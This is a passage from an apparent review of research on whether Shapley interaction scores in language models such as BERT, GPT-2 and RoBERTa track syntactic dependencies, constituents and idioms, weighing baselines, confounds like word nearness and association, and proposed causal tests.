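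Shorter inputs give BERT less context. When it fills a gap at position 15, it has up to 35 tokens to the right in a 50-token input, but only five in a 20-token input. Cutting a sentence in the middle also removes words that connect others in the syntax tree. If a verb at position 21 links two earlier phrases, the syntactic distance between them still depends on that verb, which is no longer in BERT's input. Shorter inputs could therefore have weakened a real syntactic effect in BERT.

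With a fixed number of model runs, estimation error is larger for longer inputs. Less error in the 2025 version could have made GPT-2's correlations clearer, but it would not explain why BERT's became less consistent. Neither version states how many orderings it used, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Lost context in BERT and reduced noise in GPT-2 could together cause the reversal, as could a change in the baseline or the code. Computing both models' scores at both lengths, with everything else fixed, would distinguish between these explanations.

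### The printed formulas

The formulas in the two versions don't settle which quantity Singhvi and colleagues computed. Both print the score for tokens i and j as

‖φ(none) − φ(i) − φ(j) + φ(i, j)‖ / ‖φ(none)‖

and define φ as a Shapley value, a weighted sum of changes in output when a set of tokens joins a coalition. Adding no tokens changes nothing, so φ(none) is zero and the formula divides by zero.

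The text describes the divisor as the norm for the entire sequence with nothing removed. This suggests that φ(i) means the output after removing i, in which case the numerator is

v(all) − v(all without i) − v(all without j) + v(all without i and j)

This is the pair difference in one context, with all other tokens present. STII averages over every context and, for 20 tokens, gives this one only about 0.5% of the weight. The two measures could therefore rank pairs very differently. The published paper names a standard sampling method, so the program probably did average over contexts, but the formula doesn't include this averaging.

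Another problem is that the weights in the published paper multiply each coalition's contribution by the number of coalitions of the same size, whereas the Shapley value divides by that number. With 20 tokens and one of them removed, each coalition of nine tokens would get a weight of 92,378, and the empty coalition a weight of 1. This looks like a printing error, since the preprint gives the usual weights for single tokens. But if the program used the printed weights, medium-sized coalitions would dominate the scores. Only the code could show whether the preprint and the published paper computed the same thing.

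### How strong is the correlation?

The published paper describes the relationship in autoregressive models as a "strong correlation". Its figure can show up to 20 correlations per model, one for each combination of pair distance (1 to 4) and prediction distance (1 to 5). GPT-2 has 15 significant correlations, all between −0.05 and −0.09, with an average of −0.07. BERT has ten, five negative and five positive, between −0.09 and 0.04. The strongest correlation is −0.09 in both models, although GPT-2 is said to follow syntax and BERT is said not to.

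Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variance in one set of ranks that the other accounts for. This share is 0.8% for a correlation of −0.09 and 0.5% for −0.07, so syntactic distance explains less than 1% of the variation in GPT-2's interaction ranks in every cell. If we take two token pairs from the same cell with different syntactic distances, the syntactically closer pair has the higher score at most about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

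These correlations can be statistically significant without being strong. BERT's correlations of 0.02 can only be significant at the stated level if their cells contain roughly 6,000 pairs or more, and with that many pairs even tiny effects are significant. An ordinary test also overstates the evidence, because pairs from the same sentence share words and model runs and so aren't independent. The consistent sign is more persuasive, since all 15 of GPT-2's significant correlations are negative. However, they aren't 15 independent confirmations, because the same sentences contribute to many cells.

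These figures may understate the effect in the model. Noise in the estimates and pooling scores from different predictions both weaken correlations. In the preprint, Singhvi and colleagues found that interactions tend to be stronger when the model's prediction is worse, perhaps partly because the scores are divided by the output's norm. Each cell therefore mixes predictions with generally high and generally low scores, a variation unrelated to the tree. Ranking pairs within each prediction, much as Jumelet and Zuidema rank partners within each sentence, would remove this variation.

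RoBERTa's ARR of 0.746 means that a word's parent outscores a randomly chosen competitor about 75% of the time, far above 53%. Any of several differences in setup could account for the gap. The RoBERTa study compares parents with all other words, including distant ones, and doesn't control for position. It also uses exact scores, a model fine-tuned on grammar, and a single output. Repeating the analysis with competitors at the same distance from the word as its parent would show how much of the 0.746 remains.

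### Why BERT's correlations have mixed signs

A positive correlation means that tokens further apart in the tree interact more strongly, which is the opposite of the hypothesis. The hidden word may explain this. In "The dogs [hidden] loudly", both "dogs" and "loudly" depend on the missing verb, so they are two links apart. They may still interact strongly, because together they narrow down which verb fits. A measure based only on the distance between the two visible words would count this as a failure, although the model is using the syntax of the sentence.

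The same can happen when GPT-2 predicts a verb from its dependents. In BERT, the two words can also be on opposite sides of the gap, as "dogs" and "loudly" are in this example. The prediction distance doesn't distinguish such pairs from pairs with both words to the left of the gap, so BERT's cells mix more kinds of pairs than GPT-2's.

Split words could also raise the correlation between syntactic distance and interaction if the syntax test included pairs of tokens from the same word. Such pairs count as zero links apart, and in an appendix to the preprint, Singhvi and colleagues found that neighbouring pieces of the same word interact less than neighbouring tokens in general. This held for English, German and Turkish in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual masked model. They think this is because one piece of a word is easy to predict from the rest.

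BERT's results only partly fit this explanation. Among neighbouring tokens, where it should matter most, three of the four significant correlations are positive. But both significant correlations for tokens three positions apart are also positive, and tokens that far apart should belong to the same word much less often. Leaving out all pairs at syntactic distance zero would be an easy way to test the explanation.

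### How far the results extend

The comparison between autoregressive and masked models uses only one model of each kind, GPT-2 and BERT. These models differ in more than their training objective, and the published paper acknowledges that it doesn't compare different architectures trained on the same objective. Training several models of each type on the same text, with different random starting weights, would show whether the difference comes from the objective or is specific to these two models.

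The models are also old, with none later than 2020. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* warns that its findings may not apply to models the size of current commercial systems. Baniecki and colleagues used newer and larger models in their experiment on Gemma 3, but they compared the scores with pairs that people had marked, not with a dependency tree.

Larger models could plausibly show a stronger or weaker link between interaction and syntax. A model that predicts text better may rely more on grammar over long distances, which would strengthen the link. It may also handle common constructions so reliably that a single word, such as a plural subject, determines the verb's form regardless of the other words. Its use of grammar would then be closer to additive, and the interaction scores would fall even as its command of syntax improved.

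## Phrases, constituents and idioms

A dependency link joins two words, so researchers can compare it directly with the interaction score for that pair. Constituents are harder to compare because they can contain any number of words and nest inside one another. Researchers need a score for groups of words and a rule for building a tree from those scores.

### Merging words into a tree

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, treat a group of words as one player. The words of a group S enter the input together, so the group has a Shapley value, just as a single word does. Its interaction benefit is

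B(S) = φ(S as one player) − Σ φ(a, with the rest of S removed)

where the sum runs over the words a in S.

For two words, the benefit equals SII. In the toy model, "not good" as a unit adds −2 to an empty input and −1 to "very", so its Shapley value is the average, −1.5. From this we subtract the value of each word when the other is removed from the game, which is 0 for "not" and 5 for "good" (the average of 4 and 6). The benefit is therefore −1.5 − 0 − 5 = −6.5. The same calculation gives 2.5 − 0 − 1 = 1.5 for "very good" and −2.5 + 3 − 1 = −0.5 for "not very".

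The tree starts with every word as a separate node. At each step, the program merges the two adjacent nodes a and b with the highest density:

density(a, b) = |B(a, b)| / ( |B(a, b)| + |B(left neighbour, a)| + |B(b, right neighbour)| + |φ(a)| + |φ(b)| )

For nodes with several words, B(a, b) is the benefit of the merged group minus the benefits inside each part. The density is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5 + 0.67 + 1.67) = 0.35 for "very" and "good", and 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5 + 3.33 + 0.67) = 0.08 for "not" and "very". The program therefore merges "very good" first and then adds "not", giving the constituent structure (not (very good)).

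This result depends on the rule that only neighbours can merge. "Not" and "good" have by far the strongest interaction and would otherwise merge first, but they aren't adjacent. Zhang and colleagues' density formula for non-adjacent nodes gives this pair 0.48.

Zhang and colleagues checked how often this happens in film reviews. Over the first five merges, a non-adjacent pair had a higher density in 0 to 3% of cases for BERT and 6 to 19% for an LSTM. These rates may be too low, because the formula for non-adjacent nodes includes interactions with up to four neighbours in the denominator instead of two, which lowers the density of such pairs.

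### Trees from five kinds of network

Zhang and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier to judge the sentiment of film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) and the acceptability of sentences (CoLA). The classifiers were BERT, a Transformer, an LSTM, ELMo (an earlier pretrained language model) and a CNN, which detects patterns in short windows of words. They replaced missing words with padding and estimated Shapley values from random orderings. The values became stable at about 1,000 samples, though BERT needed more than the other models.

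The method's first test used 2,048 artificial functions of 11 yes-or-no variables, each built from groups joined by AND and OR. The method's trees recovered 97.8% of the true groups on average, compared with 27.8% for random trees. Merging the neighbours with the highest signed SII recovered almost every AND group but no OR groups, because two inputs joined by OR have a negative interaction (1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1). Using absolute SII values raised the average only to 61.3%, so ignoring the sign can't fully explain the method's higher score.

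The trees for real sentences depended on the task. For acceptability, BERT usually joined noun phrases first and attached the subject almost last, while the Transformer tended to add neighbouring words one after another. For sentiment, most networks first joined words with strong positive or negative associations. One tree merged "inconsistent" with "emotional", then joined the result to "a wildly", although "wildly" modifies "inconsistent" and "a wildly" isn't a phrase.

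### Comparison with a parser

Zhang and colleagues compared their trees with those of the Berkeley Neural Parser, although they did not aim to fit a human parse and they argue that word interactions in a network needn't match a person's understanding of them. The table shows the unlabelled F1 score, which combines the share of a tree's groups that are in the parse with the share of the parse's groups that are in the tree. A perfect match scores 100.

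| Source of the tree | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36.1 | 17.7 |
| ELMo | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| CNN | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| LSTM | 12.7 | 29.1 |
| Transformer | 3.5 | 23.5 |
| Random | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Left-branching | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| Right-branching | 60.5 | 47.4 |

Only three of the ten model trees clearly beat a random tree, and none came close to a right-branching one, which ignores the model and always splits off the first remaining word. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the interactions have little to do with syntax. This seems right for these classifiers, especially on sentiment, which hardly requires a network to build full phrases. BERT's score doubles when the task is acceptability, so the trees partly reflect what the classifier has to decide.

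"The dog chased a cat" shows why right-branching trees tend to fit English well. Apart from the whole sentence, its constituents are "the dog", "chased a cat" and "a cat". A right-branching tree contains the last two, so it recovers two of the three without any knowledge of the words.

Merging only neighbours also guarantees some agreement, because every group is then an unbroken string of words, as in an ordinary phrase-structure parse. Five words allow 14 such binary trees, or 105 if any two nodes can merge. A random tree from the 14 contains an average of one of the three constituents, compared with 0.37 for a random tree from the 105. The whole sentence is a group in every tree, so it should not count towards the score. Zhang and colleagues apparently left it out, since counting it would give left-branching trees far more than 2.7 on short sentences.

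A fair test therefore needs two baselines for English: a random tree built under the same adjacency rule, and a right-branching tree, which is harder to beat. For a mainly left-branching language such as Japanese, the left-branching tree would be the harder baseline. A separate score for the constituents that a right-branching tree always misses, such as the subject "the dog", would also help. BERT tends to attach the subject late, which could give it an advantage on these constituents that the overall F1 does not show.

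### Splitting from the top

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduces HEDGE, a method that divides a text from the top down. HEDGE first splits the whole text where the Shapley interaction between the two sides is weakest. It then splits at the weakest point in any of the resulting pieces, and repeats this until only single words remain. To save computation, it considers only the neighbouring pieces as context.

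HEDGE gives a different tree for the toy phrase. It measures the output for the predicted label, which is criticism here, so all the outputs change sign. Before this change, adding "not" to "very good" lowers the output from 6 to −1, and adding "not very" to "good" lowers it from 4 to −1. After it, the interactions are 7 and 5. HEDGE splits the phrase where the interaction is weaker, between "not very" and "good", and returns ((not very) good). Building the tree from the top therefore contradicts the parse, although building it from the bottom with the same eight outputs supports it.

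On film reviews, HEDGE's most important phrases often cut across constituents too. In "a waste of good performance", it selected "waste of good", separating "good" from "performance". This phrase helps explain a negative classification because it shows that "waste" overrides "good". Nine annotators who saw the reviews with HEDGE's top phrases correctly guessed an LSTM's prediction in 89% of cases, the best result among eight methods. Chen and colleagues did not compare HEDGE's trees with syntactic parses.

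Chen and colleagues argue that splitting works better than merging because the bottom level has more units, so its scores contain larger errors, and early mistakes carry over into later merges. Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result when they compared their merged trees with their own version of HEDGE. They scattered the words of each method's top phrase through the sentence and measured how far the predicted label's probability fell. The merged trees gave larger drops in all five networks, though the drops for ELMo were close, at 0.133 and 0.131. For BERT, their version of HEDGE scored 0.033, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported more than 0.1, so differences in implementation or training may matter more than whether a method splits or merges.

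HEDGE can't group words that aren't adjacent, as *PE* (2024) points out. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) drops this restriction but requires about n² attribution scores for a text of n words. Grouping separated words makes sense for explaining "not" and "good", but it means that not all of the groups can be constituents in an ordinary parse.

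### Taking the parse as given

*LS-Tree* (Chen and Jordan, 2019) uses a parser's tree to choose which coalitions of words to evaluate. It runs the model on the words under each node, replacing all other words with padding or another placeholder, and fits one score per word to the outputs by least squares. A node's interaction is the change in these scores when the node's own output is added to a fit that excludes all larger groups.

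For (not (very good)), the single words "not", "very" and "good" score 0, 0 and 4. The model outputs 6 for "very good", and including this output raises the scores of "very" and "good" by 0.67 each, a signed interaction of 1.33. Including the full phrase then lowers the three scores by 3.96 in total. The method never runs the model on "not very" or "not good", so it can't detect that a model groups the words differently.

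Chen and Jordan's method can still show how a model treats a known phrase. In BERT, the node that joined "but" to its neighbouring phrase had 2.1 to 3.4 times the average interaction, depending on the dataset. In three restaurant and travel reviews, the node above "while" scored 2.17 times the average when the word meant "whereas", but less than a tenth of the average when it meant "during the time that" or "a period of time". These examples suggest that the score depends on a word's meaning as well as its place in the tree, though three reviews are only an illustration.

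*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) surveys a related method, SyntaxShap, which explains next-word predictions by selecting coalitions along paths in a dependency tree. The parse determines what both methods measure, so agreement with it is not a finding. Repeating the analysis with an incorrect tree for the same sentence would show whether the correct tree explains the model better.

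### Letting the model delete the words

Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, had people and language models delete words themselves. A participant saw one example, such as "She had an idea" shortened to "she had", then had to shorten a new sentence, such as "We put some orders together", in the same way. "We put together" removes the constituent "some orders", while "We put some" removes "orders together", which isn't a constituent. This method needs no baseline because the model always reads intact sentences.

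People and ChatGPT deleted complete constituents more often than chance in English and Chinese. On sentences with the same structure in both languages, people did so in 93% of English tests and 97% of Chinese tests, while ChatGPT did so in 87% of English tests and 43% of Chinese tests. Results for GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 were generally consistent with ChatGPT's. An LSTM trained only on this deletion task barely exceeded chance after one example and needed about 50 to reach the rate of people and ChatGPT.

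Liu and colleagues then paired the same sentence with many different examples, which led participants to delete different strings. They reconstructed a constituency tree from these deletions. *Nature Human Behaviour* published a version of the study with 372 human participants in September 2025, and Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* reprints its abstract.

This is better evidence for constituents in large models than the interaction trees, though it concerns behaviour in one unusual task. The example always removes a constituent, and removing one often leaves a fluent sentence. A model that prefers fluent answers would therefore delete many constituents too. The LSTM doesn't rule this out, because it had no pretraining from which to learn what fluent text looks like. A stricter test would use sentences in which removing a non-constituent also leaves good English.

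A grammar also requires more than a tree for each sentence. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (2026) observes that methods for extracting parses from large language models don't necessarily learn reusable phrase types or the probabilities of rules. An interaction tree has the same limitation. It may correctly group the words within "the dog" and within "a cat" without showing that the model treats both as the same kind of phrase.

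### Idioms

"Close call" and "near miss" are both familiar two-word phrases, but only "near miss" keeps the ordinary meanings of its words. Linguists call "close call" a strong multiword expression and "near miss" a weak one. If interaction reflects meaning that the separate words don't provide, it should be higher in strong expressions than in weak ones with the same grammar.

*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* reports STII scores for token pairs in multiword expressions in GPT-2 and BERT. Singhvi and colleagues used an automatic tagger to mark the expressions in Wikipedia text, then compared token pairs at equal distances from each other and from the predicted token. Pairs inside an expression had higher scores than the average pair, and pairs in strong expressions scored higher than those in weak ones. The differences were larger when the predicted token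 was close to the pair.

The comparison with weak expressions is the most valuable part because it helps separate the effect of unusual meaning from that of familiarity. Singhvi and colleagues take it to confirm that meaning drives the interactions, not just frequent co-occurrence. This is somewhat too strong, since they don't report matching the two groups for frequency or for how fixed their wording is. Saphra and Lopez showed with artificial data that memorised sequences alone can raise interaction.

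The predicted token may be part of the idiom. GPT-2 can predict "leg" after "break a" because the two words together begin a familiar string, whether or not it has learned that people use the phrase to wish someone luck. Excluding predictions of tokens within the idiom would remove this effect. Comparing literal and idiomatic uses of the same words would be better still, because this would hold the string and its frequency constant.

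The result for BERT is more secure than the one for GPT-2. In their preprint, Singhvi and colleagues found higher interaction within expressions in BERT at all distances, but in GPT-2 only when the two tokens were further apart and further from the prediction. The published paper reports the effect in GPT-2 at all distances, strongest for nearby predictions. As with the syntax results, it doesn't explain the change.

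### Pieces of a word

In XLM-RoBERTa, neighbouring tokens interact less when they are pieces of the same word, even across languages that build words as differently as English, German and Turkish. Stronger interaction therefore doesn't always indicate a tighter unit. A program that merged the most strongly interacting tokens first would often join a piece of one word to the next word before completing the first.

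Singhvi and colleagues' explanation is that a piece of a word is easy to predict from the rest of the word. In support, they report that interaction correlates more strongly with prediction error for pairs of pieces from the same word than for pairs in general.

Redundancy between the two pieces themselves would have the opposite effect. Suppose either piece alone identifies the word and raises the output by 1, and having both adds nothing more. The pair difference is then 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which is a strong interaction once we drop the sign. The explanation therefore works only if the surrounding tokens already make the missing piece predictable. Dividing by the norm of the output may also lower the score, because the next token is often an easily predicted piece of the same word, which makes the divisor large.

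### Groups of three or more

A pairwise analysis can give a three-word idiom the same scores as three separate two-word effects. Suppose one model returns 1 for "kick the bucket" and 0 for any smaller subset of its words. A second model returns 0 for single words, 1/3 for any two of the words and 1 for all three. STII gives every single word 0 and every pair 1/3 in both models, even though only the first model treats the phrase as an indivisible unit.

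The interaction benefit of Zhang and colleagues doesn't distinguish these models either. It adds up all interactions inside a group, whatever their size, so it is 1 for the whole phrase in both. The three-word Möbius coefficient does distinguish them, because it is 1 for the first model and 1 − 3 × 1/3 = 0 for the second.

In the limitations section of *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, Singhvi and colleagues propose extending the analysis from pairs to triples and larger groups, which they expect would allow a fuller study of tree structure. This is quite practical for short sentences. A 14-word sentence has 364 triples, but their exact scores can be computed from the same 16,384 model runs as the pair scores. It has only 91 unbroken strings of two or more words, so a researcher could compute the interaction benefit of every candidate constituent.

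Such a study should compare strings of equal length, since longer strings contain more interactions to add up. In "the sun is shining in the sky", for example, the constituent "in the sky" should have a larger benefit than "shining in the" if the model composes the sentence by phrases. Comparing many such strings would test constituency directly, without a merging rule that forces every sentence into a tree.

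## Other explanations for a match with a parse tree

A model can produce high interaction scores on dependency links without combining words by grammar. Linked words tend to be near each other and frequently occur together in text, and heads are often the words that matter most to the output. The match may also depend on the choice of parser or come from the scoring method itself. There is a control for each explanation, but the interaction studies of English dependencies ran only a few of these controls.

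### Nearness

Interactions between words weaken with distance, and most heads are close to their dependents. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues, 2021) found that 49% of the dependency links in a set of hand-parsed newspaper sentences join neighbouring words. Connecting each word to the next one therefore recovers 49% of the links. This percentage is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of a parse's links that a reconstructed tree contains, ignoring direction.

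A nearness rule can also score competitively on average relative rank (ARR), the measure that Jumelet and Zuidema used. The rule ranks each word's partners from farthest to nearest, and tied words share their ranks. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", it gives the parent of "I" a relative rank of 1 and the parent of each "the" 0.9. The parents of "sugar", "into" and "butter" get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The ARR, averaged over these six words, is 0.72, and calculating it doesn't require running a model.

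For comparison, SII's best average for RoBERTa was 0.746. We can't infer from a single sentence how the distance rule would do on the whole test set, but the result suggests that chance, at 0.5, is too easy a standard. Jumelet and Zuidema compared their scores only with chance, and their appendices don't include a distance rule. Adding one would require only the parses they already had.

Saphra and Lopez controlled for nearness by comparing word pairs at equal distances, as did Singhvi and colleagues. Hoover and colleagues used random trees with the same distribution of link lengths as the real tree, a control that would also suit interaction scores. If the scores match the real tree better than they match these random trees, the typical length of a link can't be the whole explanation.

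### Important words

A word with a large effect on the output can rank high as a partner for every other word, as "mixed" might in this sentence. Always ranking "mixed" first and the remaining words by nearness raises the ARR from 0.72 to 0.85, fairly close to the 0.93 for joint ablation.

The control is to rank each word's partners by the size of their individual effects, v(all) − v(all without j). For a 14-word sentence this takes 15 model runs, which the exact SII calculation already includes. None of the three studies reports such a ranking. Saphra and Lopez scale their score in a way that reduces the problem, and they found no clear correlation between interdependence and word frequency. Singhvi and colleagues' scaling doesn't help, because it leaves the order of pairs within a prediction unchanged.

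A stricter control would subtract each word's average interaction from its pair scores. This might also remove real structure, because a verb with many dependents should have a high average if the model follows the tree. A match that remains after the subtraction is good evidence for syntax, but one that disappears is ambiguous.

### Words that go together

"Ravens" and "flew" are linked in "Several ravens flew out of their nests", and they also tend to occur together. A model might respond to the familiar combination rather than to the grammatical relation. Hoover and colleagues tested how far such associations follow dependency links. They used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance, and adapted it to take account of the rest of the sentence:

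CPMI(i, j) = log( p(word i | all other words) / p(word i | all other words except j) )

A masked model supplies both probabilities. For each sentence, Hoover and colleagues built the tree with the highest total CPMI whose links don't cross.

An interaction score would measure the same quantity as CPMI if the output were the probability of the sentence's own words instead of a label or the next token. If v(S) is the log-probability that the words in S appear in their positions, then the pair difference Δij(S) is the mutual information of i and j given S. CPMI estimates this quantity with all the other words as context.

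The table shows the proportion of parse links that each method found in 1,700 newspaper sentences. Word2Vec is an older model that gives each word a fixed vector, so its measure of the association between two words is the same in every sentence. XLNet is a language model trained to predict words in random orders.

| Source of the tree | All links | Links between neighbours | Other links |
|---|---|---|---|
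| Random | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Adjacent-word rule | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Word2Vec | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| BERT base | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| BERT large | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| DistilBERT | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| XLNet base | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.25 |

None of the models beat the adjacent-word rule overall. BERT large found 81% of the links between neighbouring words but only 13% of the others, barely more than a random tree. Results were similar in other languages. Multilingual BERT scored 0.46 in German, where the adjacent-word rule scored 0.42, and 0.49 in Korean, where the rule scored 0.58. Measuring associations between parts of speech instead of words didn't help either; the best score was 0.48.

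Hoover and colleagues conclude that statistical dependence is a poor predictor of grammatical dependence. They mention that Tianyi Zhang and Tatsunori Hashimoto reported similar numbers that year but were more optimistic about them. Association alone is therefore unlikely to make interaction scores reproduce a whole tree, but it could still explain why they match certain links. XLNet's associations recovered 47% of the links between verbs and their direct objects, and Word2Vec's recovered 35%, compared with 21% for the adjacent-word rule.

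The interaction studies only partly controlled for association. Saphra and Lopez's split by word class is a rough control, Singhvi and colleagues controlled for familiarity only in their test of idioms, and Jumelet and Zuidema had no control for association. One could test its effect by replacing "ravens" with "pigs", which keeps the grammar but weakens the association. If "pigs" and "flew" still have a high score relative to the other pairs, familiarity isn't the main cause.

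### The choice of parse

Grammarians disagree about which word is the head in some constructions. In "into the butter", one scheme makes "into" the head of "butter", while Universal Dependencies makes "butter" the head of "into". Switching to Universal Dependencies changes the parent of two of the six non-root words in the example sentence, which lowers the nearness rule's ARR from 0.72 to 0.67. In principle, the switch could move a method's ARR for this sentence by up to a third, with no change in the model.

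The studies didn't all use the same annotation scheme. Saphra and Lopez's hand-annotated trees follow Universal Dependencies, while spaCy's English parser, which the other two studies used, treats prepositions as heads. No study scored its results under a second scheme, and the two that used spaCy didn't repeat the test on hand-corrected parses. Both checks would take little extra computation because they reuse the same interaction scores.

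The parse may also be too coarse. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) examined subjects and verbs in three kinds of embedded clause, similar to those in "saw her leave", "wanted her to leave" and "thought that she left". It kept the distance between subject and verb in the Universal Dependencies tree constant, but the distance in the models' internal representations still differed. Subject and verb were closest in clauses like the one in "thought that she left" and furthest apart in clauses like the one in "wanted her to leave". The pattern held in 13 models, including when the main verb stayed the same. A score that departs from the tree may therefore reflect a grammatical distinction that the tree leaves out.

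### The method itself

An untrained network with random weights has learned nothing about English, so if its interaction scores match a parse tree, the match must come from the network's architecture, the word order or the scoring method. None of the three studies included an untrained network as a control in its English test.

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) trained a probe to recover dependency trees from the internal representations of several models. The probe reached a UUAS of 59.8% on a random, untrained recurrent layer placed on top of word embeddings, compared with 48.9% for simply linking adjacent words. A score of 60% would therefore not be evidence that a layer had learned syntax.

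An untrained model can't replace the other controls, though, because a method could easily beat it and still do worse than a rule based only on word order. In *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), trees from an untrained BERT gave only 10.2% of words the correct parent, while a rule that always picks the next word as the parent was right for 35.0%.

The table summarises which controls the three studies ran.

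| Explanation | Saphra and Lopez | Jumelet and Zuidema | Singhvi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness | Equal distances | None | Equal distances |
| Important words | Partial, by scaling | None | None |
| Association | Partial, by word class | None | Idioms only |
| Choice of parse | Hand-annotated, one scheme | None | None |
| Method itself | None | None | None |

### What structural probes can show

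A structural probe takes the difference between two words' internal representations, h(i) and h(j), and multiplies it by a matrix B:

distance(i, j) = ‖B(h(i) − h(j))‖²

Hewitt and Manning trained B on parsed sentences so that this distance approximated the number of dependency links between the words. They then connected the words of each new sentence into the tree with the smallest total distance. The UUAS was 77.0% for ELMo, 79.8% for BERT base and 82.5% for BERT large. A matrix that reduced the representations to 64 or 128 dimensions did about as well as a larger one.

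The probe's scores are far above those of any control, so the trees can be read from the representations. But the probe is trained on parses, and a model may store information that it never uses. Interaction scores need no training on parses, and anything that changes them also changes the output, but they don't show why two words interact.

The distance between words also affects probes. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. When they used adverbs to separate subjects from their verbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a depth of ten in the tree, the probes did no better than the raw representations without a trained matrix. The predictability of the words made little difference, which counts against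 association as the main explanation for the probes' success. Overall, the probes still recovered links far more accurately than a rule based on word order.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) studies the same problem by scoring each type of dependency relation separately, which interaction studies could also do. A good average score may come mostly from links that are easy to find. In Hoover and colleagues' data, the adjacent-word rule finds 52% of the links between determiners and nouns but only 3% of those between coordinated words.

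### Trees without a trained probe

Perturbed masking is closer to interaction scores because it needs no parses for training. Wu and colleagues hide word i from BERT and record the model's representation at that position. They then hide word j as well and measure how far the representation moves. This distance is the impact of j on i, and a standard algorithm builds a tree from the impacts. They supplied the correct root of each sentence, both for their own method and for the rules they compared it with.

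| Measure, on 1,000 English sentences | Perturbed masking | Next word as parent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct parent | 41.7% | 35.0% |
| Correct link, either direction (UUAS) | 52.1% | 39.9% |
| Lenient about competing schemes | 69.6% | 41.2% |

The advantage grows as the measure allows more disagreement about heads. In "on Sunday", for instance, the method's head was "on", while the annotated head was "Sunday". But Wu and colleagues admit that their best method does not go much beyond word order and that it mostly finds simple, local relations.

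"Perturbed Masking" also tested a version that measures the change in the probability of the hidden word instead of the change in its representation. The share of correct parents fell to 34.1%, slightly below the rule's share. Interaction scores are also based on outputs, so they might miss structure that is visible inside the model. Like Value Zeroing, both versions of perturbed masking measure influence rather than interaction.

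For constituents, perturbed masking reached an F1 score of 42.1 on a standard test set, compared with 39.8 for right-branching trees. *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency* (2023) reports a substantial improvement over earlier methods of this kind, again without training the model on parses.

### A low match is weak evidence too

These controls make it harder to infer syntax from a high match. It is also hard to infer the absence of syntax from a low match, because a model can use grammar additively and a poor baseline can hide the structure, as a baseline of zeros did for the bracket network.

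One of the models Hoover and colleagues tested was an LSTM trained both to predict words and to reconstruct parse trees. Its associations matched the parse with a UUAS of 0.45, while the same architecture trained only to predict words scored 0.44. Training on trees may not have changed how the model predicts words, or it may have changed this in a way that associations don't reveal. In a BERT model that they followed through training, the match peaked after 100,000 steps, although the model's predictions kept improving until about a million. Across sentences, the match was unrelated to how confidently the models predicted the words.

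The choice of output may also contribute to a low score. After "I mixed the sugar into the butter", the next word hardly depends on the link between "the" and "sugar". An average over all links would include that pair, even though the link may have mattered for an earlier prediction. Jumelet and Zuidema also point out that no single hierarchy captures every aspect of a language, so there was no reason to expect an ARR near 1.

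### The case for a partial match

Defenders of interaction scores can reply that nobody has claimed to have built a parser. If syntactically close words interact more than other words at the same distance, the scores contain information that word order doesn't. Controlling for distance may even be too strict. The words in "very good" are both adjacent and syntactically linked, so comparing them only with other adjacent pairs discards any part of the syntactic effect that coincides with nearness.

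This answers the objection about nearness well, but not the one about association. Hoover and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Futrell and colleagues, which found that the parts of speech of linked words predict each other better than those of unlinked words at the same distance. A model that relied on such regularities could therefore show a small syntactic effect at every distance, much like the one in GPT-2. Whether this counts as using syntax depends partly on the definition, since patterns among parts of speech make up much of what a grammar describes. The objection about association is more serious if the associations are between particular words.

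### Tests that change the structure

Singhvi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is only correlational and recommend studying the causal role of interactions. One way to start is to change the parse while keeping the relevant words in place. For example, "The guard thought tourists waited" and "The guard near tourists waited" differ only in their third word, but the subject of "waited" is "tourists" in the first sentence and "guard" in the second.

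If the model combines subjects with their verbs, the score for "tourists" and "waited" should be higher in the first sentence, and the score for "guard" and "waited" higher in the second. Nearness and word association would not produce this reversal. The changed word could affect the scores in other ways, so the test needs many sentence pairs with different verbs and prepositions. It should also include an untrained model.

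A stronger test would change how the model represents the sentence's structure. In "The guard saw the tourist with binoculars", the phrase "with binoculars" can attach to "saw" or to "tourist". A researcher could use a structural probe to find how the model represents this choice, then edit the representations towards the other reading and run the remaining layers. The same edit would have to apply in every coalition that contains the edited words. If the model uses this information, its answer to "Who has the binoculars?" should change, and the strongest interactions of "with" should move from one possible head to the other. Random edits of the same size would show whether any disturbance has this effect.

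Training can change the structure as well. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) describes a way to feed parse trees into Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Structural probes then recovered more syntax, mainly from the lower and upper layers, and the models improved on two tests of grammatical judgement, BLiMP and CoLA. Computing interaction scores before and after such training would show whether the scores respond to a known increase in syntactic information. The comparison would also need a third version of the model, trained the same way but with scrambled trees, to separate the effect of syntax from that of extra training.
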